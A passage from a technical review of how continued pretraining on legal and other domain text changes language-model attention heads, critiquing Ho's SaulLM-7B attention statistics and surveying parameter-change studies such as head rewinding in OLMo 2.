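After continued pretraining, skewness was negative for all seven concepts except Prohibitory Action. After instruction fine-tuning, skewness rose and kurtosis fell for all seven, though kurtosis fell only slightly for Role. Entropy rose for every concept except Role. Ho interprets the negative skewness as attention being diverted from legal concepts, and the high kurtosis as instability. He thinks the later changes show that instruction fine-tuning stabilised the model and spread the effects of training over more heads.

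The first reading is based on a mistake about what skewness measures. If 1,000 heads each gained 0.001 of attention share for a legal phrase and the other 24 each lost 0.03, the gains would total 1.00 and the losses 0.72, so the mean shift would be slightly positive, at about +0.0003. The skewness would still be about −6.3, far more negative than any value in the table.

Skewness is calculated from each head's distance from the mean shift, so adding 0.01 to every shift would leave it unchanged, even though attention to the legal phrase would clearly increase. Multiplying every shift by ten would also leave it unchanged. The same is true of kurtosis, and of entropy if the bins run from the smallest shift to the largest. The table therefore doesn't show whether attention to legal terms rose or fell on average, or by how much.

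In Ho's layer results, for example, Definiendum and Evidence Object have the most negative skewness after continued pretraining, yet both are among the four concepts for which he found no discernible change in average attention.

Some of these values may come from just a few heads. A single head whose shift lies ten standard deviations below the mean contributes about −1 to the skewness and nearly 10 to the kurtosis. Such a head would be interesting to study, but we could infer little from it about the other 1,023.

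High kurtosis can also occur when training has no systematic effect. Suppose every head's shift is random, but for a tenth of the heads the standard deviation is three times as large as for the rest. The kurtosis is then 8.3 (or 5.3 as excess kurtosis), well within the range of the table. Heads in a language model could plausibly differ in this way, since a head that nearly always attends to the previous token has less room to change than one that responds to content. In the same example, the skewness of 1,024 independent heads would typically differ from zero by about 0.4 by chance, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.33 for Condition.

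The three statistics are also not independent. If the bins have equal widths, one extreme head widens every bin, and most of the other heads end up in the same few bins. That one head therefore raises kurtosis and lowers entropy. In the SaulLM-7B-Base results, Definiendum has both the highest kurtosis and the lowest entropy, while Fact Elements has the lowest kurtosis and the highest entropy. The fall in kurtosis and the rise in entropy after instruction fine-tuning are probably a single finding.

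More neutrally, the table shows that a minority of heads changed much more than the rest, and that this was somewhat less pronounced in the instruction-tuned model. We can't tell from kurtosis whether such concentrated change is instability or useful specialisation. The claim that skewness moved towards balance also has exceptions, since absolute skewness rose from 0.33 to 0.39 for Condition and from 1.14 to 1.33 for Prohibitory Action.

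### Average shifts by layer

Ho also averaged the shifts over the 32 heads of each layer, and these averages do show whether attention rose or fell. For Fact Elements, Evidence Object, Definiendum and Role, the layer means rarely left the range from −0.01 to +0.01 after either continued pretraining or instruction fine-tuning.

For some concepts, attention rose slightly in early layers, especially in the instruction-tuned model, and then often fell in later ones. This happened with Condition, Permissible Action, Prohibitory Action and, within its narrow range, Evidence Object. Mindstone's *Investigating the Effects of Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning on LLM Reasoning*, a transcript of a talk by Ho, gives rough sizes for these changes. Some of the early gains, which came in about the first three or four layers, reached 2.5 to 5 percentage points, and some of the later losses exceeded 5 points. Instruction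 fine-tuning typically added about half a point over continued pretraining alone.

A mean loss of 5 points in a layer isn't trivial, but it is measured as a share of the attention that remains after removing the first token. If a head gives 90% of its attention to that token, a 5-point loss is only half a point of its total attention. Most of Mistral 7B's heads attend strongly to the first token, and Ho doesn't report how strongly, so the later losses may matter less than they seem to.

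Ho explains the pattern with earlier research suggesting that early layers attend broadly and capture high-level content, while later layers attend narrowly and handle local detail. On this view, legal training helped the model use legal concepts to represent a passage as a whole but hurt its handling of the next few words. But Vig and Belinkov, whom he cites for this difference between layers, found that the deepest layers of GPT-2 captured the most distant relationships between words. Lower attention to a phrase in later layers could also be harmless, because earlier layers may already have copied the relevant information into other tokens' vectors.

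In these seven passages, attention to legal terms, averaged within each layer, did not rise across many layers and concepts. This counts against the hypothesis that training on 30 billion tokens of mostly legal text made Mistral 7B's heads generally attend more to legal terms.

### "Notice of retrenchment"

To see what individual heads had learned, Ho drew heatmaps of the attention weights between pairs of tokens. His main example is head 31 in layer 3, on a passage about the date when "the notice of retrenchment was given to the workman". In Mistral 7B, the words "was", "given" and "to" attend strongly to "notice". He suggests that the head may have captured something of legal substance, since effective notice has to be given to someone, and he cites a 1950 US Supreme Court decision on the subject, *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.*

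Those links are weaker in SaulLM-7B-Instruct. Attention to "notice" and "of" changed, but attention to "ret", "rench" and "ment", the three pieces of "retrenchment", did not. In head 16 of layer 28, attention to "jud", one piece of "Adjudicating Authority", increased, but attention to the rest of the phrase did not. Ho concludes that legal training adjusted Mistral 7B's existing patterns and added none that match legal concepts as lawyers define them.

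The first example may have a simpler, grammatical explanation. "Notice" is the subject of "was given", and an attention head that links verbs to their subjects would produce the same pattern for "the box of apples was given to the neighbour". It would also attend to "notice" rather than "retrenchment", because "notice" is the main noun of the subject. Running a few everyday sentences of this form through both models would show whether legal training changed anything specific to law.

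A model that understands "notice of retrenchment" also probably doesn't need to attend to all five of the phrase's tokens. Each token's vector can include information from the tokens before it, so a head that attends only to the last piece, "ment", could still pick up the whole phrase. Different heads can also attend to different pieces. The paper shows only two of the 7,168 combinations of heads and passages, which is too few to establish that legal training created no new patterns anywhere.

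A more basic problem is that the heatmaps compare Mistral 7B with the instruction-tuned model, so either continued pretraining or instruction tuning could have weakened the links to "notice". The same heatmaps for SaulLM-7B-Base would separate the effects of the two stages.

Ho made a stronger claim in his talk than in the paper. According to the Mindstone transcript, he said the training had not improved or changed the model's understanding of notices of retrenchment "in any way". An attention pattern in one head can't support a claim about what the whole model understands. Ho also described more attention to "notice" in the talk, whereas the paper describes weaker links to it from three particular words. Both could be true if other words in the passage attended to "notice" more.

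### What seven passages can support

Ho chose the right base model and reported statistics for the two training stages separately. The study's main weakness is that it has only one passage per concept, so nobody can separate the effect of a concept from the effect of the sentence it appears in. Prohibitory Action may have stood out because legal training affects attention to prohibitions differently, or because of the length of one sentence in the Motor Vehicles Act and the marked phrase's position in it.

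The large number of heads doesn't make up for having only seven passages, because all 1,024 heads process the same words. The passage is the sensible unit for a significance test, but Ho reports no such test. Six negative results out of seven are only weak evidence of a pattern, because a fair coin gives six or more tails in seven tosses about 6% of the time. The rise in skewness after instruction fine-tuning is more convincing, since seven out of seven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But that calculation assumes the passages are independent, although three come from the same Act, and it doesn't show whether a second training run would give the same result.

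The study also lacks general texts and a reference run, so the shifts may not be specific to legal passages or to legal training. Attention weights exist only for particular texts, so the results depend on a very small dataset of seven passages. Ho nevertheless presents attention as a measure that doesn't depend on a dataset and so avoids the quality problems of legal benchmarks.

Some findings hold despite these objections. In this pair of models and on these passages, continued pretraining didn't broadly increase attention to the marked legal phrases. A few heads changed much more than most. The instruction-tuned model usually gave the phrases slightly more attention than the model with only continued pretraining. I would not rely on more specific results, such as a ranking of legal concepts by how much attention they gained or lost.

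### Other tests of legally trained models

Nobody seems to have repeated these measurements on a larger set of texts. The closest thing to a larger study of the same model is *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested SaulLM-7B-Instruct alongside a Chinese legal model and two general-purpose models on 100 randomly chosen cases from each of several legal datasets. It measured how the words in a case affect a model's output, but did not measure attention weights.

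They picked ten informative phrases in each case and recorded the model's score for its judgment with every possible combination of phrases masked, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions. From these scores they worked out which phrases act together. In the simplest form of the calculation, the joint effect of phrases A and B is

$$I_{AB} = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

where $v$ is the score when only the listed phrases are visible. Legal experts and volunteers labelled each phrase as relevant to the judgment, irrelevant, or forbidden because it described someone else's actions. An effect counted as reliable to the extent that it rested on relevant phrases, and a joint effect that required a forbidden phrase counted as unreliable.

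In one case, Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM-7B-Instruct correctly judged Andy's offence to be assault, but reliable effects made up only 41.5% of the total strength of the effects behind that answer. The phrase "with a shovel", which describes how Bob killed Charlie, raised the score for Andy's assault by 0.93, while "bit" raised it by 0.33. In a robbery case, changing the victim's occupation from judge to volunteer changed the model's answer from "Robbery" to "Not mentioned".

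Chen and colleagues conclude that more than half of the interactions were unreasonable in both legal and general-purpose models. But their labels are strict, counting anger and a preceding argument as irrelevant even though a court might consider either when judging intent or provocation. The reliable share for SaulLM-7B-Instruct also ranged from about 35% to more than 80% across the published examples.

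A model can attend more to legal terms without improving, because a phrase can be legally important and still be the wrong one to use. In the shovel example, more attention to "with a shovel" would raise a head's attention share for legally significant facts, but it could make the model's judgment of Andy worse.

The study can't show what legal training changed, since it didn't include Mistral 7B. Its two general-purpose models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, are twice as large and have different training histories. On the LexGLUE cases, they differed sharply from SaulLM-7B-Instruct on one measure, the proportion of positive and negative effects that cancel out, which was 30% for the legal model and more than 95% for both others. The gap disappeared on LegalBench, where the proportion was 77% for the legal model and 75% and 83% for the others.

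*Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (Belew, 2025) has a better comparison but uses much smaller and older models. They are versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that reads text in both directions and learns to fill in masked words. One version, LegalBERT, received an additional million training steps on US court decisions. Belew says the general-purpose version received the same number of extra steps on Wikipedia, which would make it a reference run. But his link for that model leads to ordinary BERT, so it may not have had the extra training.

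He fine-tuned both models on CaseHOLD, a task in which a model reads a passage from a judicial decision and chooses which of five statements describes the cited case's holding. LegalBERT scored 0.681 and the general-purpose model 0.620. LegalBERT correctly answered 682 questions that the general-purpose model got wrong, but missed 355 that the general-purpose model got right. Some of these differences would occur between any two training runs.

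To find out which words influenced the answers, Belew used integrated gradients. This method moves the input gradually from a blank baseline $x'$ to the real text $x$ and adds up how sensitive the output $F$ is to each input component along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

On CaseHOLD, the attributions for a text summed to −3.53 on average in the general-purpose model and −1.35 in LegalBERT. This difference is hard to interpret because each sum equals the model's output for the real text minus its output for the baseline. The sums therefore depend on how each model responds to a blank input as well as on how it processes legal language. Belew used the default baseline of zeros and left choosing a better one for future work.

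He attributes most of the differences among his four models to their tokenizers. Tokenizers can't explain the difference between LegalBERT and the general-purpose model, because they share one, but they may explain how the other two legal models differ, since those learned their vocabularies from legal text. Like the study by Chen and colleagues, this one measures how words influence answers, and the models had also been narrowly fine-tuned on the task.

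Newer models would allow a cleaner test. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) describes continued pretraining of ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, on court opinions. On a task using US Supreme Court decisions, the base model scored 65.3 on one accuracy measure, the adapted model scored 67.5, and a model trained from scratch on legal text scored 63.4. The adapted checkpoints are public in two sizes, so researchers could check whether attention changes the same way in both.

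### Legal information in models without legal training

A general-purpose model may already represent many legal distinctions, in which case continued pretraining would add less. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for 26 fact patterns that matter in US trade-secret disputes, such as whether the plaintiff took security measures or the defendant bribed an employee. They used base versions of two Qwen3 models and Gemma 2 2B, with no continued pretraining on legal text.

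They generated about 7,900 short passages, averaged each model's internal vectors over each passage, and trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to detect each pattern. The probes ranked passages with the pattern above those without it almost perfectly. Their AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was at least 0.998 for all 26 patterns in all three models.

Zhang and Ashley also broke the vectors down into thousands of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a middle layer, a single well-chosen feature reached an average AUC of about 0.95, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for five random ones. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best single detector for two patterns that lawyers treat as distinct: that someone could reverse-engineer a product, and that the defendant did.

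These results fit Ho's suggestion that legal training mostly adjusts what a model already has, but they support it only weakly. A classifier that used only words and word pairs did nearly as well as the probes, so the vectors may have carried little more than the vocabulary of the passages. Zhang and Ashley recommend testing passages with different legal facts but similar wording.

In an informal experiment with 49 landmark US Supreme Court cases, probes for broader principles such as due process and federalism worked in most instruction-tuned models but failed in most base models. Instruction tuning may have created these representations, or it may have led the models to start working out an answer by the end of the prompt, where the experiment read their internal vectors. The estimates are noisy because there were only 49 cases and each vector has thousands of numbers. The experiment also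 compared models before and after instruction tuning, so it doesn't show the effect of continued pretraining.

In that experiment, the heads in Gemma 2 27B whose output best matched the principles gave little of their attention to obvious keywords such as "speech" or "press". Most of it went to words that were neither keywords nor general legal terms. If heads in SaulLM-7B work similarly, legal training could change how they handle a case without changing the share of attention they give to the phrase a researcher has marked.

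A further experiment points to the parts of the model that compute attention. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, studied seven general-purpose models on Chinese, US and Swiss legal questions and on four non-legal tasks. They use "neuron" for a single component of an internal vector, including the vectors of queries and keys. They estimated each neuron's influence by multiplying its activation $h_i$ by the sensitivity of the correct answer's probability to it:

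$$A_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial P(y \mid x)}{\partial h_i}$$

They then set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero. Accuracy on the task fell to nearly zero in most cases, but not when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, the influential neurons were concentrated in the queries and keys of roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. Legal training that altered the queries and keys would probably alter attention too, because they determine the attention weights. In the two Gemma models, the influential neurons were mostly in the middle feed-forward parts.

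The locations of the influential neurons don't show where legal reasoning happens, because within each model their distribution was much the same for mathematics, medicine and translation as for law. A loss of legal knowledge also wouldn't explain such a complete collapse in accuracy. Guessing on the five-option CaseHOLD questions would get about 20% right, but Qwen3-8B got 0.2%, so it had probably stopped giving usable answers.

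The baseline scores raise a similar doubt. Switching off random neurons raised Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on the Chinese legal questions from 13% to 37%, and Qwen3-8B's on the Swiss questions from 14% to 44%. Damaging a model shouldn't improve its knowledge of law, so the original scores may partly reflect trouble with the answer format. However, Onami and colleagues found somewhat more overlap among the neurons for the three legal tasks, and in three of the models, suppressing the neurons for one task tended to hurt performance on the other two. Repeating the analysis on Mistral 7B and SaulLM-7B-Base would show whether continued pretraining changes these neurons more than others.

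## Which attention heads change most in other domains

Ho's results suggest that a few heads in SaulLM-7B shifted far more than the rest, but seven passages are too few to identify them. Comparing parameters avoids having to choose texts, because a head's matrices stay the same whatever the model reads. Borodin and colleagues made the most detailed such comparison, using OLMo 2 models after continued pretraining on mathematics, instructions, code and general text. Some heads changed a lot in every domain, while others changed mainly in one. In one model, they undid the changes to more than half of the heads without a clear loss in mathematics, which means that many of those changes contributed little to the new skill.

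### Two measures of parameter change

The simplest measure is the Frobenius norm. Subtract the base model's matrix from the adapted model's, square every entry of the difference, add the squares and take the root:

$$\|\Delta W\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{a,b} (\Delta W_{ab})^2}$$

If the four entries of a small matrix change by 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0, the norm of the change is 0.5. One head's query matrix in Mistral 7B has about 524,000 entries (4,096 × 128), and the norm reduces all their changes to one number, which measures how far the parameters moved but not in which direction.

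The norm also depends heavily on the training mix. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (2025) describes continued pretraining of Llama 2 7B on a new language, with and without some English text. Without English, the parameters moved further in the first 10 steps than in the entire run with English. A difference in norm between two studies is therefore weak evidence of a difference between their domains unless the training recipes match.

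Singular value decomposition (SVD) adds information about direction. It splits a matrix into components, each with an input direction $u_r$, an output direction $v_r$ and a strength $\sigma_r$. For a head's query matrix and a token's vector $x$,

$$W_Q = \sum_r \sigma_r\, u_r v_r^\top, \qquad x\,W_Q = \sum_r \sigma_r\,(x\cdot u_r)\, v_r^\top$$

The singular values $\sigma_r$ are the strengths, and the left and right singular vectors, $u_r$ and $v_r$, are the directions. The product $x \cdot u_r$ is the amount of direction $u_r$ in the token's vector. The matrix multiplies that amount by $\sigma_r$ and adds the result to the query along $v_r$. Suppose $u_1$ is the direction that separates verbs from other words. Doubling $\sigma_1$ in training makes the query respond twice as strongly to verbs, while rotating $u_1$ makes it respond to a different feature of the token.

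To measure rotation, Borodin and colleagues compare each left singular vector before and after training:

$$a_r = \big|\,u_r^{\text{base}} \cdot u_r^{\text{adapted}}\,\big|$$

This agreement is 1 if the direction hasn't changed and 0 if the new direction is perpendicular to the old one. Averaging it over a head's components gives one number per head. The formula ignores the sign because reversing both $u_r$ and $v_r$ doesn't change the matrix, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*.

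Agreement can exaggerate a change when two singular values are nearly equal, because the directions of their singular vectors are then barely determined and a tiny change can rotate them a long way. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 1.01 and 1.00 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and we add 0.01 to each of the zeros. The Frobenius norm of this change is 0.014, about 1% of the matrix's norm, and the singular values move by about 0.6%. But the singular vectors rotate by 32 degrees, and their agreement drops to 0.85. If the diagonal entries are 2 and 1 instead, the same change rotates the vectors by less than one degree.

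### What changed in the OLMo 2 models

Borodin and colleagues studied four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The 7B model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, like Mistral 7B. For the 1B and 7B models, they took checkpoints that OLMo 2's developers had trained on 4 trillion tokens and, in most runs, continued pretraining for another 20 billion. The 13B model had been trained on 5 trillion tokens, and they continued for another 10 billion. For the 32B model, they analysed the developers' own checkpoints from before and after continued pretraining.

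The mostly synthetic mathematics corpus contained about 10.7 billion tokens, so a 20-billion-token run went through it about twice. The instruction runs continued pretraining on the FLAN collection and StackExchange posts rather than adding a separate instruction fine-tuning stage. The learning rate started at its final pretraining value and fell to zero, which avoids the disturbance that raising it again can cause.

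In all of these models, continued pretraining barely changed the singular values. Borodin and colleagues tested whether the small changes mattered by putting the base model's singular values back into the mathematics model while keeping its new singular vectors. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, stayed the same, so the adaptation was in the singular vectors. The singular values do still matter, since randomly shuffling all of them reduced the model's quality almost to zero.

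Continued pretraining on general text rotated the vectors less than training on mathematics or instructions did. In the 1B model's query matrices, some heads had low agreement after all three kinds of training, while others changed much more in one domain than in another. The 7B and 13B models also had such outlier heads in comparisons of mathematics with instructions. The evidence on code is more limited because the 1B model adapted little to it, solving only 9% of the problems in a programming test after training, up from 4%.

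Heads changed by clearly different amounts only after long pretraining. Borodin and colleagues also trained 1B models from scratch on 20 billion to 400 billion tokens before continuing on a new domain. After only 20 billion tokens of pretraining, the later changes were spread fairly evenly over the heads. This is unsurprising, because 20 billion tokens of mathematics doubled that model's total training, while the same run added only 0.5% for the model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. Most general-purpose models adapted today have had long pretraining, so the uneven pattern is the relevant one for them.

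Borodin and colleagues suggest a different explanation. From about 100 billion tokens of pretraining onward, the singular values of many heads bunched together in narrow peaks, and the vectors that rotated most during continued pretraining belonged to those peaks. They think this structure helps a model adapt quickly. But the singular values in a peak are nearly equal, and a small parameter change can therefore cause a large rotation of their vectors. A head with many of these near-ties would show low agreement after training on any corpus, which could explain why some heads seemed to change in every domain. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the left and right singular vectors rotate together during post-training, the stage after pretraining. Near-ties would produce this, but so could a substantial change in the matrix.

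Near-ties can't explain the whole pattern, because they don't affect the Frobenius norm, which also varied widely between heads in the same layer. The difference in agreement between the mathematics and text runs is also more reliable than either value alone, since both runs started from the same matrices with the same near-ties.

Yu and colleagues compared language and vision models before and after fine-tuning on single tasks and found that the leading singular vectors hardly rotated, while weaker components and deeper layers changed more. The main predictor of how much a component changed was the size of the update relative to the component's original strength. They could also swap the top 30 singular vectors between BERT models fine-tuned for different tasks without much loss in performance. This suggests looking at strong and weak components separately, since the average similarity across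 all of a head's components could be low mainly because the weak ones rotated.

### A score for domain-specific change

With the general-text run as their reference run, Borodin and colleagues scored head $h$ in layer $l$ as

$$s_{l,h} = \text{scale}\big(\|W^{\text{domain}}_{l,h} - W^{\text{base}}_{l,h}\|_F\big) - \text{scale}\big(\|W^{\text{reference}}_{l,h} - W^{\text{base}}_{l,h}\|_F\big)$$

The scaling assigns 0 to the head with the smallest change in a run and 1 to the head with the largest. Suppose the changes range from 2 to 12 in the mathematics run and from 1 to 5 in the reference run, and consider two invented heads:

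| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the mathematics run | 10 | 7 |
| Scaled to 0–1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Change in the reference run | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Scaled to 0–1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score | −0.1 | +0.4 |

Head A changed more than Head B during training on mathematics, but it changes a lot whatever the text is. Head B has the higher score because its change is more specific to mathematics.

The scaling removes any overall difference between the runs. If every head changed twice as much in the mathematics run as in the reference run, every score would be zero. The score can therefore rank heads by how specific their changes are to mathematics, but it can't measure how much mathematics changed the model as a whole. A single extreme head can also compress the scaled values of the others.

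The two runs can change a head differently and still give it a score of zero. If training on mathematics moved the head's parameters by $D$ and training on general text moved them by $-D$, the two norms would be equal and the score would be zero, although the resulting matrices would differ by $2D$. Also computing $\|W^{\text{domain}} - W^{\text{reference}}\|_F$ would reveal such cases.

### Rewinding heads

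To see which changes mattered for mathematics, Borodin and colleagues rewound heads in the adapted model, resetting each head's query, key, value and output matrices together to the base model's values. Rewinding any single head changed quality by less than two percentage points on average, and for some heads it improved quality.

They then rewound more and more heads in various orders. The best-known results come from rewinding heads in the 7B mathematics model from the lowest score to the highest. Rewinding about 15% of the heads (roughly 150 of 1,024) raised GSM8K accuracy by up to 4%, and they could rewind up to 60% without a significant loss. Their conference slides also give a 2% gain and a 25% limit, probably for the 1B model.

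To compare orderings, they rewound the heads in each order and then in reverse, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. A larger area means the ordering better separates important heads from unimportant ones. The "greedy" ordering ranks heads by how much accuracy falls when each is rewound alone.

| Ordering | Area, 1B model | Area, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 19.1 | 5.0 |
| Difference in agreement, mathematics minus text | 11.7 | 5.1 |
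| Difference in scaled Frobenius norms (the head score) | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| Agreement in the mathematics run alone | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Frobenius norm in the mathematics run alone | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and the share of heads from 0 to 100, an area of 6 means the two curves are 6 percentage points apart on average. Subtracting the reference run's change doubled the area in the 1B model but raised it only from 4.9 to 6.0 in the 7B model. At that size, a plain norm from the domain run therefore retains much of the useful information, which matters for SaulLM-7B because it has no reference run. The head score outperformed the greedy ordering only in the 7B model, and by one point.

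Part of the 60% figure may arise because the lowest-scoring heads changed little in the mathematics run, though they changed a lot in the reference run. Rewinding a head that barely changed undoes very little, so accuracy should drop little at first under any sensible ordering.

The 4% gain is harder to explain, because it implies that some of the changes from continued pretraining made the model worse at GSM8K. Evaluation noise is unlikely to account for all of it, since repeated evaluations on random subsets of the test gave the 7B model an accuracy of 0.698 with a standard deviation of 0.005. But GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so a single accuracy measurement has a sampling error of about 1.3 points, and choosing the best point on a curve exaggerates the gain. The published error estimates also don't include variation between training runs.

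Larger models showed similar gains. In the 13B mathematics model, rewinding raised accuracy on MATH-500, a harder problem set, by 2.2%, though a gain that small on 500 problems could be chance. In the 13B instruction model, rewinding more than 60% of heads to their base values caused no loss on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. In the checkpoints that OLMo 2's developers adapted, gains on GSM8K reached 6.3% at 13B and 3.6% at 32B.

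The 32B model scored higher on GSM8K with every attention head rewound than it did when fully adapted. The changes to its heads were not needed for its performance on that test, so any benefit from continued pretraining must have come from other parameters, such as those in the feed-forward layers.

In the 1B model with only 20 billion tokens of pretraining, by contrast, rewinding heads reduced accuracy quickly under every ordering. Borodin and colleagues attribute this to the even spread of changes across the model's heads. Accuracy may also have fallen simply because rewinding returned the heads to a state in which they had barely learned to process language.

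The changes were redundant within matrices too. Borodin and colleagues decomposed each parameter change with SVD and removed its weakest components. They could remove half of the components in the 7B model and 70% in the 13B model without a measurable loss on GSM8K. In the 1B model, removing 30% lowered accuracy by about a tenth.

All of this evidence comes from one model family, one training method and a handful of benchmarks. GSM8K is also an unusually favourable test, because the mathematics corpus includes its training problems. Heads that seem dispensable on GSM8K may matter for proofs or long calculations.

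### Attention or feed-forward layers

Adaptation to a new language seems to rely more on attention. In *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied continued pretraining across several language families, scripts and model sizes. Attention parameters changed more than feed-forward parameters, and replacing the attention components substantially reduced performance. Yet swapping half of the parameters between the base and adapted models reduced performance by only 0.3%. They conclude that continued pretraining preserves a shared core that solves tasks and mainly retrains the layers that connect it to the new language.

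The contrast with the 32B OLMo 2 model may arise because a new language brings different word order, grammar and ways of splitting words into tokens, so the model has to learn new rules for combining nearby tokens, while English mathematics uses mostly familiar grammar. In *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite several studies, including the one by Tran and colleagues, that find attention updates more important than feed-forward updates for adaptation across languages. They point out that attention gives a model access to earlier tokens, which it needs for basic grammatical processing.

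Results from medical models seem to point the other way. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared medical models with the models they were built from. They concluded that medical training mostly amplified existing directions in attention and added new ones to the feed-forward layers. The medical models had been fine-tuned, including instruction fine-tuning, so the results are not direct evidence about continued pretraining.

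They took the parameter change $\mathcal{T}$ for each matrix and measured how much of it lay within the base matrix's main output directions, $U_k$:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\|U_k U_k^\top \mathcal{T}\|^2}{\|\mathcal{T}\|^2}$$

(They print the formula without the squares, but the reported scores match their other figures only if the squares are included.) A score near 1 means that training reused existing directions, and a low score means that it added new ones. They chose $k$ so that the retained components accounted for at least 99.75% of the sum of squared singular values.

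However, the score depends on the shape of the matrix. In Llama 3 8B, the gate and up matrices, which expand a token's vector in the feed-forward part, have 14,336 outputs but only 4,096 inputs, so each has at most 4,096 output directions. If every entry changed at random, at most 28.6% of the squared change (4,096/14,336) would fall within those directions on average.

| Matrix in the Llama-based medical model | Outputs × inputs | Alignment | Most expected from a random change |
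|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 0.751 | 1 |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 0.914 | 1 |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 0.971 | 1 |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 0.800 | 1 |
| Gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 0.278 | 0.286 |
| Up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 0.281 | 0.286 |
| Down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 0.975 | 1 |

The low scores for the gate and up matrices are almost exactly what random changes would produce. The same is roughly true of the medical model built on Qwen2.5 7B, where the random value is at most 0.189 and the scores are 0.195 and 0.211. In Qwen's code model, the scores of 0.460 and 0.443 are well above that level, so its feed-forward changes aligned with existing directions more than chance would predict. The high scores in attention aren't strong evidence of amplification either, because a random change to those matrices could also score highly. The claim that medical knowledge enters through new feed-forward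 directions therefore needs a comparison with random changes of the same size.

Even at face value, the two studies wouldn't contradict each other, because Tran and colleagues compared the sizes of the changes, while Tanwar and colleagues mainly compared their directions. A matrix can change a great deal along directions it already has. The published figures for the Llama-based medical model allow a rough comparison of size. The sum of squared changes is about 6.2 times as large in its feed-forward matrices as in its attention matrices. The feed-forward matrices have 4.2 times as many parameters, so a typical feed-forward parameter changed about 20% more than a typical attention parameter.

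Medical fine-tuning and continued pretraining on a new language therefore seem to differ in the size of the changes they cause. *Understanding Affective Adaptation in Multimodal Foundation Models* (2026) compared four models narrowly fine-tuned for emotion-related tasks and also found that feed-forward matrices generally changed more than attention matrices. Neither comparison separates the effect of the subject from that of the training method. A fair test would continue pretraining the same base model in two separate runs, one on English medical text and one on general text in a new language, with the same schedule and share of replayed text.

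Tanwar and colleagues also subtracted the whole parameter change from each medical model and tested the result, which should by definition be the model from which training started. The Llama-based model's average score on medical questions fell from 72% to 25%, yet the original Llama 3 8B scored 69% in their baseline test. The two tests must have differed in some way, perhaps in the prompt format, so the drop can't measure how much medical knowledge the parameter change contained.

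English legal text is probably more like mathematics or medicine than like a new language, so much of SaulLM-7B's adaptation plausibly took place outside its attention heads. Ho's small average shifts in attention are compatible with this but don't establish it.

### From parameters to attention weights

A head's parameters can change a lot without the head attending to different tokens, since the change may be mostly in its value and output matrices. Borodin and colleagues rewound the query, key, value and output matrices together, so their results can't show whether a head mattered because of which tokens it attended to or because of the information it passed on from them.

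Query and key changes can also cancel. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), which analyses fine-tuning, shows that training can rotate two linked matrices while leaving their combined effect almost unchanged. For a head without position encoding, multiplying both matrices by the same rotation $R$ gives

$$(x_i W_Q R)(x_j W_K R)^\top = x_i W_Q R R^\top W_K^\top x_j^\top = x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$$

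If training multiplies $W_Q$ and $W_K$ on the right by the same rotation, every attention score stays the same, although both matrices may have changed a lot. The Frobenius norm of the change can then be large, but the left singular vectors still agree, because the rotation affects only the right ones. Comparing the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ before and after training avoids this problem for scores without position encoding. Position encoding restricts which rotations cancel in this way.

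The effect of a change to a head also depends on the vectors that reach it. In statutes, a large change along a rare direction would have little effect on attention, while a small change along a common direction could affect nearly every token. Attention could also change indirectly, even in the 32B model with every head rewound. Its heads had their original matrices but still received vectors from adapted feed-forward layers.

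Comparing parameters for SaulLM-7B would require only the two sets of published parameters and no legal texts. It would give a query and output change for each of the 1,024 heads, but only one key and value change for each group of four heads. The heads with the largest changes in $W_Q W_K^\top$ would be good candidates for measuring attention on a large set of statutes and ordinary texts. Borodin and colleagues leave combining their method with an analysis of activations to future work, so their results don't yet show whether the heads that changed most for mathematics attend to different tokens than before.

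## Whether heads keep their functions after continued pretraining

Borodin and colleagues found that some heads' parameters change a great deal during continued pretraining. A changed head may still do the same job, but this seems to depend on what the job is. Heads that find a passage in the prompt and copy it mostly keep doing so, while heads that recall facts learned in training seem to change more when the model learns new facts.

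As of 2026, nobody appears to have tracked whether attention heads keep their functions through continued pretraining on law, medicine or another professional field. The closest evidence comes from studies of continued pretraining on longer documents and on invented biographies.

### Identifying a head's function

One way to identify a head's function is to see where it attends in a specially constructed text. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tests for induction heads with random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A later appears again. At the second A, an induction head should attend to B. Xu compares its attention to B with an even spread over the other tokens:

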